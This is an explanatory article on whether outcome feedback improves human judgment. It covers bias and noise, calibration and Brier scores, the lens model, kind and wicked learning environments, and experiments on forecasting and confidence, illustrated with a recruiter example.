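# Outcome feedback: when seeing how things turned out improves people's judgment

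## Outcome feedback and how improvement is measured

Outcome feedback is information about what happened, or what the right answer was, that people receive after making a judgment. A weather forecaster gets it the next morning, and a doctor may get it when a laboratory result comes back. Psychologists have long studied whether it improves people's later judgments, with mixed results. In *Learning judgment and decision making from feedback* (2011), Harvey concludes that outcome feedback helps people learn relatively simple tasks, but that in more complex ones it appears to have no effect or to make performance worse.

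A recruiter for a sales team reads an application, scores a test, and holds an interview, then uses these cues to predict how well the applicant would sell. A cue is any piece of information that people use to predict an outcome, and cue validity is the strength of its relation to that outcome. She hires some applicants and turns others away. A year later, she receives the sales figures of those she hired and has to interpret them. A promising hire who sold little may have been a poor choice, or may have lost the region's largest customer in the first month. After interpreting the figures, she may or may not change how she judges the next applicant.

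Learning can break down at any of these steps. The recruiter never sees how much the applicants she rejected would have sold. Good mentors may have raised the sales of those she hired. When several cues and a good deal of luck affect each result, she can't tell from a single sales figure which cue misled her. She also needs a ground truth, which is a correct answer established independently of the person judging. Sales figures come close to that, but her own appraisal of a hire would not, since her first impression could influence it.

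### Outcome, performance and cognitive feedback

Suppose the recruiter predicted that a new hire would sell £400,000 worth of goods, and he sold £310,000. The £310,000 is outcome feedback. Performance feedback is information about how accurate her judgments are. Her manager might tell her that eleven of her last twenty predictions came within a tenth of the true figure. Cognitive feedback is information about the cues or how she uses them. She might learn that test scores track sales more closely than interview impressions do, or that she relies almost entirely on the interview.

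Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues divide cognitive feedback into three kinds in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992). Task information describes how the world works (test scores predict sales), cognitive information describes how the judge works (a recruiter relies on the interview), and functional validity information describes how well the two match. The recruiter could receive any of these without being told how a particular hire turned out.

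Experimenters sometimes use the labels interchangeably. This hardly matters for two-option questions, because someone who hears "wrong" after choosing between two cities has also learned the right answer. It does matter for numerical predictions, because someone who hears only "wrong" doesn't learn how far off they were or in which direction.

### Bias and noise

Two recruiters predict the first-year appraisal scores of the same four hires. One is 10 points too high every time. The other is 10 points too high, then 10 too low, then too high, then too low. Both miss by 10 points on average, but the first recruiter's error is all bias, which leans consistently in one direction, and the second's is all noise, which is scatter with no consistent direction. In squared terms the split is exact:

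mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

This gives 100 + 0 for the first recruiter and 0 + 100 for the second. The first could correct her predictions by subtracting 10 from each. No constant adjustment would fix the second's predictions, but averaging them with those of other judges would cancel much of the scatter. In real data, luck in the outcomes also adds to the scatter of the errors, so a researcher who wants to isolate noise in the judgments can show people the same case twice and compare their answers.

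Noise alone can make judgments much less accurate. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's own judgments, estimating the weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and then applied the model to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage came from applying the same weights every time, which the clinicians did not do.

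Anyone evaluating feedback therefore needs to measure both bias and noise. A training course could reduce people's bias but increase their noise, and an evaluator who looked only at average error would conclude that the course had no effect.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Judges can also say how confident they are. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. When a well-calibrated recruiter gives hires a 70 per cent chance of success, about 70 per cent of them succeed. Discrimination is the ability to tell apart cases that will have different outcomes. A recruiter who knew only the base rate, the share of all hires who succeed, could give every hire that same chance and be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

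The usual summary measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write each forecast *f* as a probability between 0 and 1, and write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = mean of (*f* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Take ten hires, of whom seven succeed. A recruiter who gave each of them a 0.9 chance of success is off by 0.1 on seven and by 0.9 on three, so her score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. A recruiter who said 0.7 each time scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who answered 0.5 to everything would also score 0.25, so the first recruiter's confidence has cost her all the benefit of knowing that most hires work out.

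The gap between 0.25 and 0.21 is purely a matter of calibration. A standard decomposition, due to another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, makes this visible:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base rate × (1 − base rate)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a forecast and the share of successes among the cases that received it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. With a base rate of 0.7, the last term is 0.21 for everybody. Miscalibration adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 for the recruiter who always said 0.9 and nothing for the one who always said 0.7. Discrimination subtracts nothing for either recruiter, because each gave every hire the same forecast.

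Suppose a third recruiter gave five hires a 1.0 probability of success, and all five succeeded, while she gave the other five 0.4, and two succeeded. She is also perfectly calibrated, but the success rates in her two groups are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the base rate, which lowers her score by 0.09, from 0.21 to 0.12. A recruiter can get from 0.25 to 0.21 just by learning that about seven in ten hires succeed, but to reach 0.12 she has to learn which hires are more likely to succeed. A recruiter's Brier score can therefore improve after feedback even if she gets no better at picking people.

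Ten cases is also a very small sample. Even if a recruiter's forecasts of 0.9 came true 90 per cent of the time in the long run, a set of ten would contain seven or fewer successes about 7 per cent of the time.

### Separating learning from effort

If a firm starts telling its recruiters how their hires turned out and their predictions improve, the recruiters may have learned something about applicants. They may also be taking more care because they know they will see the results, in which case the improvement will stop when the firm stops sending them.

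To tell these apart, researchers compare two groups over two sessions. One group receives feedback in the first session only, and a control group receives none. If the feedback group does better in the first session but loses its whole lead in the second, the feedback was working as an incentive. If it keeps its whole lead, the group learned something. If it keeps only part of the lead, that suggests the feedback had both effects. The control group is essential because people's judgments also change with practice, fatigue and familiarity with the task.

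The second session can also reveal the opposite mistake, where a researcher who measured only the first session would conclude that helpful feedback did harm. Harvey points out that processing feedback on earlier judgments takes mental capacity that people also need for the current judgment. They may therefore perform worse while they receive feedback, even though they are learning from it, and improve only after it stops.

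In a half-hour experiment, the second session shows only that the gain lasted some minutes after the feedback ended. A later test is needed to find out whether a recruiter would keep it until the next hiring round.

### When experience teaches

Measures like these record whether people improved, while two accounts are meant to predict when they will. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but emerges only under conditions they can specify. Both accounts are part of that consensus.

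Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts such as the commanders of firefighting companies, who often make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their joint account, skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, which are things a person could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. People also need an adequate chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

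Kahneman and Klein's account predicts real skill in nurses who detect infections in newborn babies before blood tests do, and in poker players, whose good bets pay off over time although many single bets lose. It predicts no such skill in people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts, however experienced they are. Skill should also vary within a profession, and it seems to. Weather forecasters, for example, do better with routine temperature and rainfall than with hail. Because a wrong intuition feels just like a right one, Kahneman and Klein expect confidence to be a poor guide to which kind of environment a person has learned in. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but his feeling of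 certainty did not fade.

The account's weak point is that the validity of an environment is hard to measure beforehand. Kahneman and Klein concede that the result of Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters was not obvious when he began it, and they infer that the task is impossible largely from the experts' failure to beat untrained newspaper readers. This reasoning is nearly circular. Statistical models offer a more independent check, because if a model predicts well from the available cues, those cues must carry information. In a review of 136 comparisons that Kahneman and Klein cite, statistical prediction beat clinical judgment in 63, roughly tied with it in 65 and lost in 8. So in many of these settings there was something to learn, and experienced people had not fully learned it. Kahneman and Klein reply that the cues there are typically weak, and that people have trouble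 both detecting weak cues and applying them consistently. Their list of professions that perform poorly, taken from an earlier review, includes personnel selectors.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the cases from which a person learned with the cases that the person judges later. They call the environment "kind" if the two match apart from random error, and "wicked" if they differ systematically. Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to select candidates.

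| Past cases compared with later ones | The personnel manager's situation | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| Alike except for random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Past cases lack part of the later range | Low scorers never got the job, so the manager has not seen them work | Wicked |
| Later cases lack part of the past range | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed | Wicked |
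| Partial overlap, with systematic differences | Those selected get special treatment that raises their performance | Wicked |
| Nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

Outcome feedback is most dangerous when a judge's own actions produce the evidence. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before other signs appeared. He felt patients' tongues, going from one to the next with unwashed hands, so he gave them the disease and every outcome confirmed his diagnosis. With more practice and faster feedback, he would have become more confident and infected more people.

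Several predictions follow. Errors that persist in a kind environment come from the person, who may be combining the cues badly, while errors in a wicked environment can come from the task. Seeing more cases reduces random error but may not correct a systematic mismatch. People will also tend to apply the old lesson unchanged in a new setting, partly because it is hard to know how to correct for cases they have not seen. Finally, making the environment kind should improve judgment. Hogarth and colleagues cite earlier work by Hogarth and Soyer as some support for this last prediction. In that work, participants watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

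A kind setting can be unpredictable. Hogarth and colleagues count a setting as kind even when past and future outcomes are both nearly all luck, and they accept that people may predict less well there than in some wicked settings. Kahneman and Klein would say that no skill can develop in such a setting. In the reverse case, a valid test with years of prompt results seems to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions until the mix of applicants changes. A recruiter therefore has to ask whether her cues predict anything and whether next year's applicants resemble the people she learned from.

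Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a business publication, draws on Hogarth's earlier book to argue that wickedness, meaning missing or misleading feedback, depends on the conditions people learn in rather than on their field. Medicine has plenty of valid cues, but emergency-room doctors rarely find out what became of their patients because the patients go home or move to another ward. A hospital could send them the outcomes. A recruiter could write down her forecast on the day she hires someone and check it a year later, so that she doesn't have to rely on her memory of what she predicted.

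## Why a correct answer often fails to show what to change

Even if the recruiter writes down every forecast and gets every sales figure on time, she still has to work out from those figures how to judge the next applicant. Psychologists have studied this step since the 1950s with multiple-cue learning experiments, and Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, found 315 publications on learning from cues. In a typical experiment, a person predicts a number or a category from several cues, usually sees the correct answer, and then moves on to the next case. Some cues predict better than others, and even the best possible use of them often leaves some error.

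In 1965 Todd and Hammond gave 72 students at the University of Colorado a set of cards, each showing a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its rim. The students had to estimate a number on the back of each card, using the size of the circle and the positions of the line and pointer as cues. Nobody starts such an odd task with useful beliefs about it, so whatever people know at the end they must have learned during the experiment.

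People can learn a good deal from outcomes when there are only a few cues and their effects simply add up. Holzworth summarises a 1965 experiment in which Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and people's own weights came to about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. The same researchers gave a three-cue task to 29 nurses, who ranked the cues correctly within 20 trials. After 100 trials the experimenters swapped the weights of the best cue and the useless one, and the nurses needed more than 40 trials to rank the cues correctly again. *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance* (Rose, 1974) reviews early studies in which people learned curved relations more slowly than straight-line ones, and had particular trouble if nobody had warned them that a relation might be curved.

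### The lens model

Researchers usually analyse these experiments with the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. It places the outcome on one side, the person's judgment on the other and the cues in between, like a lens through which the person sees the outcome. The researcher fits a regression that predicts the outcomes from the cues, and its weights describe how the cues relate to the outcome. A second regression predicts the person's judgments from the same cues, and its weights describe how that person uses them.

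| Quantity | What it measures | How researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Accuracy | Correlation between judgments and outcomes |
| *G*, matching | How well the person's weights fit the true ones | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions |
| *Rs*, consistency | How steadily the person applies those weights | Correlation between the judgments and the regression that predicts them |
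| *Re*, predictability | How far the cues determine the outcome | Correlation between the outcomes and the regression that predicts them |
| *C*, non-linear knowledge | Valid knowledge that the regressions miss | Correlation between the errors of the two regressions |

Tucker put these together in 1964:

achievement = *G* × *Rs* × *Re* + *C* × √(1 − *Rs*²) × √(1 − *Re*²)

The derivation starts by rescaling the judgments and the outcomes to a variance of 1 each, so that their correlation equals their covariance. Both variables split into a part that the cues predict and a remainder uncorrelated with the cues. The covariance is therefore the covariance of the two predicted parts plus the covariance of the two remainders. The predicted parts have standard deviations of *Rs* and *Re* and a correlation of *G*, so their covariance is the equation's first term. The remainders have standard deviations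 of √(1 − *Rs*²) and √(1 − *Re*²) and a correlation of *C*, so their covariance is the second term.

Suppose a recruiter's weights are nearly right (*G* = 0.9) but she applies them inconsistently (*Rs* = 0.7), in a job where the cues predict sales fairly well (*Re* = 0.8). If *C* is zero, her achievement is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50. Raising her consistency to 0.9 would increase it to 0.65, even if she learned nothing new about applicants. Perfecting her weights without improving her consistency would increase it only to 0.56. With perfect weights and perfect consistency, she would reach the maximum of 0.8.

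Now suppose she has noticed that a good interview matters only for applicants who also have sales experience. A regression that just adds up the cues would miss this pattern. If noticing it gave her a *C* of 0.2, the second term would add 0.2 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.09, to her original 0.50.

The three-cue experiment is a real example. Its task had a predictability of 0.83, and its 57 participants had a consistency of about 0.90. Their judgments correlated at about 0.85 with the best possible predictions, which implies a *G* of about 0.94. They had mostly learned the weights, and inconsistency reduced their accuracy somewhat more than the remaining errors in weighting did.

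Achievement is a correlation, so it doesn't measure bias. A recruiter who overestimates every hire by exactly 10 points has the same achievement as one who is always right.

### What outcome feedback adds

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments (specific combinations of task and experimental conditions) and almost 320,000 judgments. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. People matched the true weights less well with more than three cues (0.71) than with two or three (0.88). The published version (2008) uses a slightly different set of 249 environments.

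People did improve with practice. Achievement rose by 0.18 from a starting level of 0.41 over an average of about 100 trials. But outcome feedback does not seem to have been the reason. Achievement rose by 0.15 in the 99 environments that included outcome feedback and by 0.26 in the ten with no feedback of any kind. The groups without feedback had started lower and had more room to improve, so the raw comparison is biased against outcome feedback. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for starting levels and task features, they found no evidence that outcome feedback helped or harmed achievement.

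With only ten environments in the comparison group, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* raises another problem: earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies. Such flaws can distort comparisons between different kinds of studies.

In some experiments, people performed worse with outcome feedback. Hammond, Summers and Deane reported this in 1973 for a multiple-cue task, and other researchers found the same in complex tasks over the next few years. In *The Effects of Feedback and Predictability of Human Judgment*, Goldsberry gave all groups equal access to information about the task, and a group that received no feedback did at least as well as the groups that received it.

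In the lens model, seeing the correct answer could do harm by making a person's judgments less consistent. When luck affects the outcomes, even someone with perfect weights will miss on most trials. If the recruiter changes her weights a little after every miss, she will treat similar applicants differently from one week to the next. Even if her average weights stayed just as good, a fall in consistency from 0.9 to 0.7 would lower her achievement from 0.65 back to 0.50.

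### Two explanations

Psychologists disagree about why people learn so little from outcomes in these tasks. Brehmer argued in 1980 that people lack the concepts needed for tasks that involve chance. Someone without those concepts might keep searching for a rule that is always right, and abandon a good rule because it sometimes fails.

Todd and Hammond had put the trouble in the feedback, since an outcome does not show people which weight to change. A little algebra makes the point. Suppose there are three cues with values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. The recruiter gives them weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, while the true weights are *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. Then

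forecast − outcome = (*w*₁ − *v*₁)*x*₁ + (*w*₂ − *v*₂)*x*₂ + (*w*₃ − *v*₃)*x*₃ − luck

She sees only the total on the left, which could come from any of the weights or from luck. A regression can separate these possibilities by using many cases together. To do the same in her head, she would have to remember the cues, forecasts and results for dozens of people.

In their own experiment with the circles, Todd and Hammond let some students compare the weights they were using with the validities of the cues. These students did better than those who saw only the number on the back of each card. Students who got both kinds of feedback did no better than those who got only the comparison.

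One way to choose between the explanations is to make the task more predictable. If chance were the whole problem, outcome feedback should then catch up with other kinds of feedback. Goldsberry expected something like this, but found that outcome feedback fell further behind feedback on people's responses as predictability rose. At its simplest, the response feedback gave only the direction of people's error. Adelman (1981) found that cognitive feedback beat outcome feedback even in a perfectly predictable task, as long as the task's content gave people no clues about how it worked. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, too, people matched the true weights about equally well in noisy and predictable environments, although those environments came from different studies and differed in other ways.

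Another way is to keep the element of chance but make the outcome more informative. Fischer and Harvey in 1999, and Harries and Harvey in 2000, used tasks in which the cues were advisers' estimates of the quantity people had to predict. Say three advisers forecast that a new hire will sell £320,000, £400,000 and £450,000 worth of goods, and he sells £310,000. The recruiter can see that the lowest forecast was close and the highest was far off. She can't make this comparison with a test score and an interview rating, because neither is a sales forecast. People learned faster from outcomes in the advice tasks than they usually do in multiple-cue tasks. Brehmer's explanation gives no reason to expect this, because the advice tasks also involved chance.

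The advantage of advice may come only partly from seeing which adviser's weight to change, and partly from knowing which way the cues point. Advisers' estimates share a scale with the outcome, so people can reasonably assume that a higher estimate points to a higher result. In an ordinary multiple-cue task, they may have to learn the direction of each cue. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Weston, Newell and colleagues, 2009) found that extra feedback could help people choose between categories if it helped them infer these directions.

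Todd and Hammond's explanation also doesn't easily account for one result. If people only lack information about the weights, supplying it should help. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), 972 students each made 300 predictions about which of two arrows would appear, based on the shape of a figure and the direction of its bars. All of them saw the outcomes. Some also received regular messages about the validity of the cues, their own use of the cues, or both, but none of these additions improved their performance. The messages may have had little to add, because two cues with two values each made only four patterns to learn.

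### Experienced judges

If Todd and Hammond are right, outcomes should be more useful to people who already know roughly how a task works, because they have fewer possible explanations for each error. A laboratory experiment in accounting fits this. Hirst, Luckett and Trotman (1999), in *Effects of Feedback and Task Predictability on Task Learning and Judgment Accuracy*, found that outcome feedback improved accuracy when predictability was high and also when it was only medium, with or without additional information about the task. Accuracy improved because the judges learned more about the task. Outcome feedback had made people less consistent in earlier psychological experiments, but it did not do so here.

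Hirst and colleagues suggest that the harm in those experiments may be less of a concern in accounting, where judges have experience with the task, but experience may not be the whole reason. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices, which could explain why accountants' consistency held up. But the experts' weights were no closer to the true ones than the novices' were, and people who began with more expertise tended to improve less over a series of trials.

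### Luck that falls in the wrong place

Chance can also block learning when it is almost obvious which weight to change. In *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning*, Ashby and Vucovich (2016) asked people to sort discs filled with light and dark bars into category A or B. In the simpler version, the best rule was to answer A if the bars were narrow and B if they were wide. In the harder version, people had to combine the width and angle of the bars in a way that is difficult to put into words. The best possible accuracy was always 80 per cent.

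Everybody saw the same discs, but the groups differed in which 20 per cent broke the rule. For some people, these were mostly discs near the boundary between the categories, where the bars were of middling width. Someone who had learned the rule could be confident about very narrow or very wide bars and would almost always be right. For other people, Ashby and Vucovich switched the category of a random fifth of the discs on each side of the boundary, so the rule failed as often for very narrow or very wide bars as for middling ones.

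In the first of two experiments, 80 students did 600 trials each. Across both experiments, people learned well when the exceptions lay near the boundary, but most of those who met exceptions everywhere learned little or nothing. This was also true in the simpler version, where they only had to find the one feature that mattered. Standard models of reinforcement learning don't seem to predict this harm. In these models, surprises drive learning, and exceptions everywhere make both correct and wrong answers more surprising. Someone following the best rule is right four times as often as wrong, so learning should, if anything, have been faster.

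Brehmer was therefore right that chance can prevent people from learning, even if it can't explain why advice is easier to learn from. The amount of chance is also a poor predictor of how much it will hinder learning. A recruiter whose failures are mostly borderline candidates has a better opportunity to learn than one whose star candidates fail as often as borderline ones, even if both recruiters have the same overall success rate.

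### Forecasting inflation

Sometimes people need to change only the general level of their judgments, and a few outcomes may be enough to show them this. In two online experiments in 2020 and 2021, researchers showed people an unnamed country's inflation figures from 2009 to 2018. People forecast the figure for 2019 and estimated the chance that their forecast would fall within 20 per cent of the true figure, then moved on to another country. Earlier experiments had usually asked for repeated forecasts of a single series. People need each new figure in a series to make the next forecast, so those experiments could not withhold outcome feedback from anyone and had no proper control group.

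In Experiment 1, people made forecasts about 20 countries, ten in each of two sessions. After each forecast in the first session, the feedback group saw the actual figure next to their own. Nobody received feedback in the second session, and the control group never received any. The researchers analysed the forecasts of 87 people.

Both groups overestimated inflation, but feedback almost halved the overestimation. The benefit lasted through the second session, which suggests that people had learned rather than just tried harder. But feedback also made the forecasts noisier, and the average size of the errors did not fall. Both effects were small, each accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's forecasts.

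The researchers suspect that people try to make a run of forecasts look as irregular as the data. Seeing the actual figures may have convinced participants that inflation was more volatile than they had thought, so they scattered their later forecasts more widely. The experiment did not test this idea.

In Experiment 2, with 388 people in the analysis, the researchers gave some people feedback after every forecast in the first session, some after every second forecast, some after every fifth and some none at all. Half the groups with feedback saw the latest figure and their own forecast, as before. The other half saw the averages of both since their last feedback and the difference between them, for example that they had overestimated by 0.52 points on average over two countries.

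Overestimation was about a third higher without feedback than with it. Receiving feedback ten times reduced overestimation no more than receiving it twice, and averages worked no better than single results. The extra noise reappeared among people who saw a single result after every forecast, but not among those who saw averages. The researchers think stating the difference made the feedback easier to process. Feedback again had no clear effect on the overall size of the errors.

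If two rounds of feedback do as much as ten, people are probably not gradually adjusting how they use the data. They may have learned only that their forecasts were too high, and the researchers suggest that a simple warning might work as well. The lesson could have been specific to 2019, when inflation fell in 14 of the 20 countries. The researchers doubt this, because people's forecasts did not drift downwards as they saw more outcomes.

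Under Todd and Hammond's account, an outcome can reveal this kind of error. Someone whose forecasts are too high for one country after another can start guessing lower without knowing how to weight the past ten years. A lens-model analysis would not have shown most of the gain, because lowering every forecast by the same amount leaves achievement unchanged, but it would have shown the extra noise as lower consistency. Some of the poor results for outcome feedback in that literature may therefore reflect what the researchers measured.

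Whether less bias is worth more noise depends on how people use the forecasts. A central bank that averages hundreds of survey answers gains from feedback, because averaging cancels most of the noise but none of the shared bias. A firm that relies on one forecaster gains little, because it has no other forecasts to average out the noise.

People were also overconfident, by an average of 28 percentage points in both experiments. Feedback reduced this by about 9 points in Experiment 1 and 5 in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, this was mainly because the feedback group's confidence stayed level while the control group's rose in the second session. The control group's forecasts had not improved, but they may have assumed that practice had helped. In Experiment 2, people who saw averages were about 5 points more overconfident than those who saw single results.

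Feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount for countries that were easy to forecast and for those that were hard. People had learned that their forecasts were wrong more often than they had thought, but not which ones were likely to be wrong. In Experiment 2, their Brier scores after feedback averaged about 0.30, still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent.

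## What feedback does to confidence

In the inflation experiments, outcome feedback made people less overconfident although their errors stayed about the same size. The usual measure of overconfidence cannot show which of its two parts has changed:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of judgments that prove right

A recruiter who is 80 per cent confident on average but right 65 per cent of the time is overconfident by 15 points. She could close the gap by lowering her average confidence to 65 per cent, without learning anything new about applicants. She could also close it by judging applicants more accurately until she is right 80 per cent of the time, even if she understands her own limits no better.

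Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) found the second route by accident in *A Little Learning*. They expected that studying solved examples of an impossible task would make people overconfident. In their first experiment, people had to say whether an American or a European had written a short Latin sentence. One group first spent five minutes studying ten specimens labelled by continent, and another group studied unlabelled ones. But the task proved learnable. On new specimens, people who had seen the labels were 75 per cent confident and 77 per cent right. The others were 65 per cent confident and 53 per cent right, so the labels had raised confidence by 10 points and accuracy by 24.

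People who had studied solved examples before predicting from price charts whether shares would rise or fall were right 49 per cent of the time and 64 per cent confident. Across the two-option tasks, people who had no labelled examples gave an average confidence of 60 to 68 per cent however well they did. In one experiment, Fischhoff and Slovic warned 76 people that the task might be impossible and invited them to answer 50 per cent throughout if they felt totally uncertain, but only 6 did.

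When people's confidence hardly changes with difficulty, they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) cites an estimate that overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out when people answer about 77 per cent of questions correctly. Anyone whose accuracy rises from 55 to 75 per cent will therefore tend to look better calibrated, even without learning anything about their own confidence.

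Some of the overconfidence in early experiments may also have come from the choice of questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues in 1991, and Juslin in 1994, argued that experimenters had chosen too many questions with counterintuitive answers. Overconfidence shrank a good deal when researchers drew questions at random from a whole topic.

### Feedback after each answer

Several experimenters have told people the right answer, or whether they were right, after each question and tracked how their confidence changed. The results depend partly on whether the questions are related (all about the size of countries, for example) or jump from one topic to another.

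Keren (1988) gave people unrelated general-knowledge questions and a visual task in which they said which side of a figure had a gap. They were overconfident on the questions and underconfident on the visual task, and feedback changed neither. Subbotin (1996), in *Outcome Feedback Effects on Under- and Overconfident Judgments (General Knowledge Tasks)*, asked people to pick the larger of two European countries or capitals in 100 pairs, then repeated the experiment with unrelated questions.

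In a 1993 study, Winman and Juslin asked participants which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes. Participants answered six blocks of 40 questions and were told whether they were right only during the middle four blocks. Their overconfidence disappeared by the fourth block and did not return when the feedback stopped. A control group that received no feedback stayed overconfident. The lasting improvement suggests that participants learned from the feedback rather than just trying harder.

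In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people forecast 55 American football games in each of four weekly sessions. Some received a list of their earlier forecasts with the actual scores of the games. This group's overconfidence fell, but their Brier scores got worse.

| Experiment | Questions | Before feedback | Effect of feedback |
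|---|---|---|---|
| Keren | Unrelated, general knowledge | Overconfident | None |
| Keren | Related, visual | Underconfident | None |
| Subbotin | Unrelated, hard or easy | Not compared here | None |
| Subbotin | Related, hard | Overconfident | None |
| Subbotin | Related, easy | Underconfident | Less underconfident |
| Winman and Juslin | Related, causes of death | Overconfident | Overconfidence disappeared |
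| Winman and Juslin | Related, comparing weights | Underconfident | None |
| Benson and Önkal | Related, football | Overconfident | Less overconfident, but no control group |

Feedback after each answer had no effect when the questions were unrelated, except in a 1992 experiment by Zakay. There it helped people who answered on a computer but not those who answered on paper, and each group had only ten people. When the questions were related, feedback sometimes helped, but the questions' difficulty doesn't explain when. In Subbotin's study it helped only on easy questions, whereas in Winman and Juslin's it removed overconfidence, the typical error on hard questions.

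In the football experiment, people's confidence might have fallen over the four weeks anyway. A similar experiment shows that such changes can be misleading. Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, asked 68 students in Turkey to spread their probabilities over six ranges of price change for each of 34 shares, once a week for four weeks. All three groups received some kind of feedback, and all were better calibrated in the last week than in the first. But their calibration had become four to six times worse in the second week, when the market moved unexpectedly. Even a forecaster who learned nothing and gave every range the same probability each week would have been better calibrated at the end than at the start.

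### Counting the errors

Feedback on related questions has an advantage, because learning of a mistake about one pair of countries may correct a belief that matters for the next pair. But feedback on unrelated questions can also teach people how confident to be. Someone who is right on only 65 per cent of the answers they feel 80 per cent sure of could learn to say they are 65 per cent sure, whatever the topics.

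To learn that they are overconfident, people have to keep count of their errors. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each of ten answers should expect two errors. If their accuracy is 65 per cent, they will typically make three or four, which is easy to put down to bad luck. The gap is clearer over 200 answers, with about 70 errors instead of the expected 40, but few people keep a tally that long, sorted by how sure they felt.

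In a 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had participants answer 200 general-knowledge questions per session for up to 11 sessions. After each session, the researchers spent five to ten minutes discussing the participant's results, including an overconfidence score and a graph of accuracy at each level of confidence. Calibration clearly improved, and most of the gain came right after the first session. Benson and Önkal found that football forecasters who received calibration feedback also improved in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Similarly, in the inflation experiments, two rounds of feedback reduced bias as much as ten did.

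Seeing a few surprising answers can sometimes reduce overconfidence without a long record of results. In 1987, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the rest were overconfident. But in 1997, Stankov and Crawford found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel conclude that feedback corrects overconfidence only as far as it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. Subbotin's results on hard related questions don't fit this conclusion neatly, because people got many wrong, saw the answers and stayed overconfident.

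### Calibration without knowledge, and knowledge without calibration

Stone and Opel tested whether training in calibration carries over to discrimination, and vice versa. They showed 84 students who knew little about art history 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard to assign to a period, and asked them to estimate the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students then split into three groups for 45 minutes before judging 100 new slides.

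The first group received performance feedback. An experimenter gave each student a graph of their calibration, discussed it for a few minutes and suggested how to improve, especially by avoiding extreme probabilities. The second group received task information, a form of cognitive feedback, in a half-hour lecture on the features of each period. They also practised on 20 of the slides. The control group did an unrelated task. The table gives the results for the hard slides before and after.

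| Group | Correct (%) | Average confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 56.2 → 58.3 | 75.0 → 68.9 | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Lecture | 57.0 → 71.4 | 74.6 → 89.8 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| Control | 58.2 → 60.4 | 77.0 → 77.2 | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The students in that group rarely answered 0 or 100 per cent afterwards and mostly stayed between 30 and 70, whereas 0 and 100 were the most common answers in the other two groups. The lecture improved discrimination, but it raised confidence more than accuracy. The effect was larger on the easy slides, where accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent and confidence from 78 to 92, increasing overconfidence from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture led students to think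 they had learned more than they had by presenting the features of each period as firm rules.

All three groups began with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. Performance feedback brought students close to 0.25, and the lecture brought them to better than 0.25, even though they were still overconfident. Foster and Hart (2022) show mathematically in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make the calibration part of the score as small as they like, so that part cannot serve as a test of expertise.

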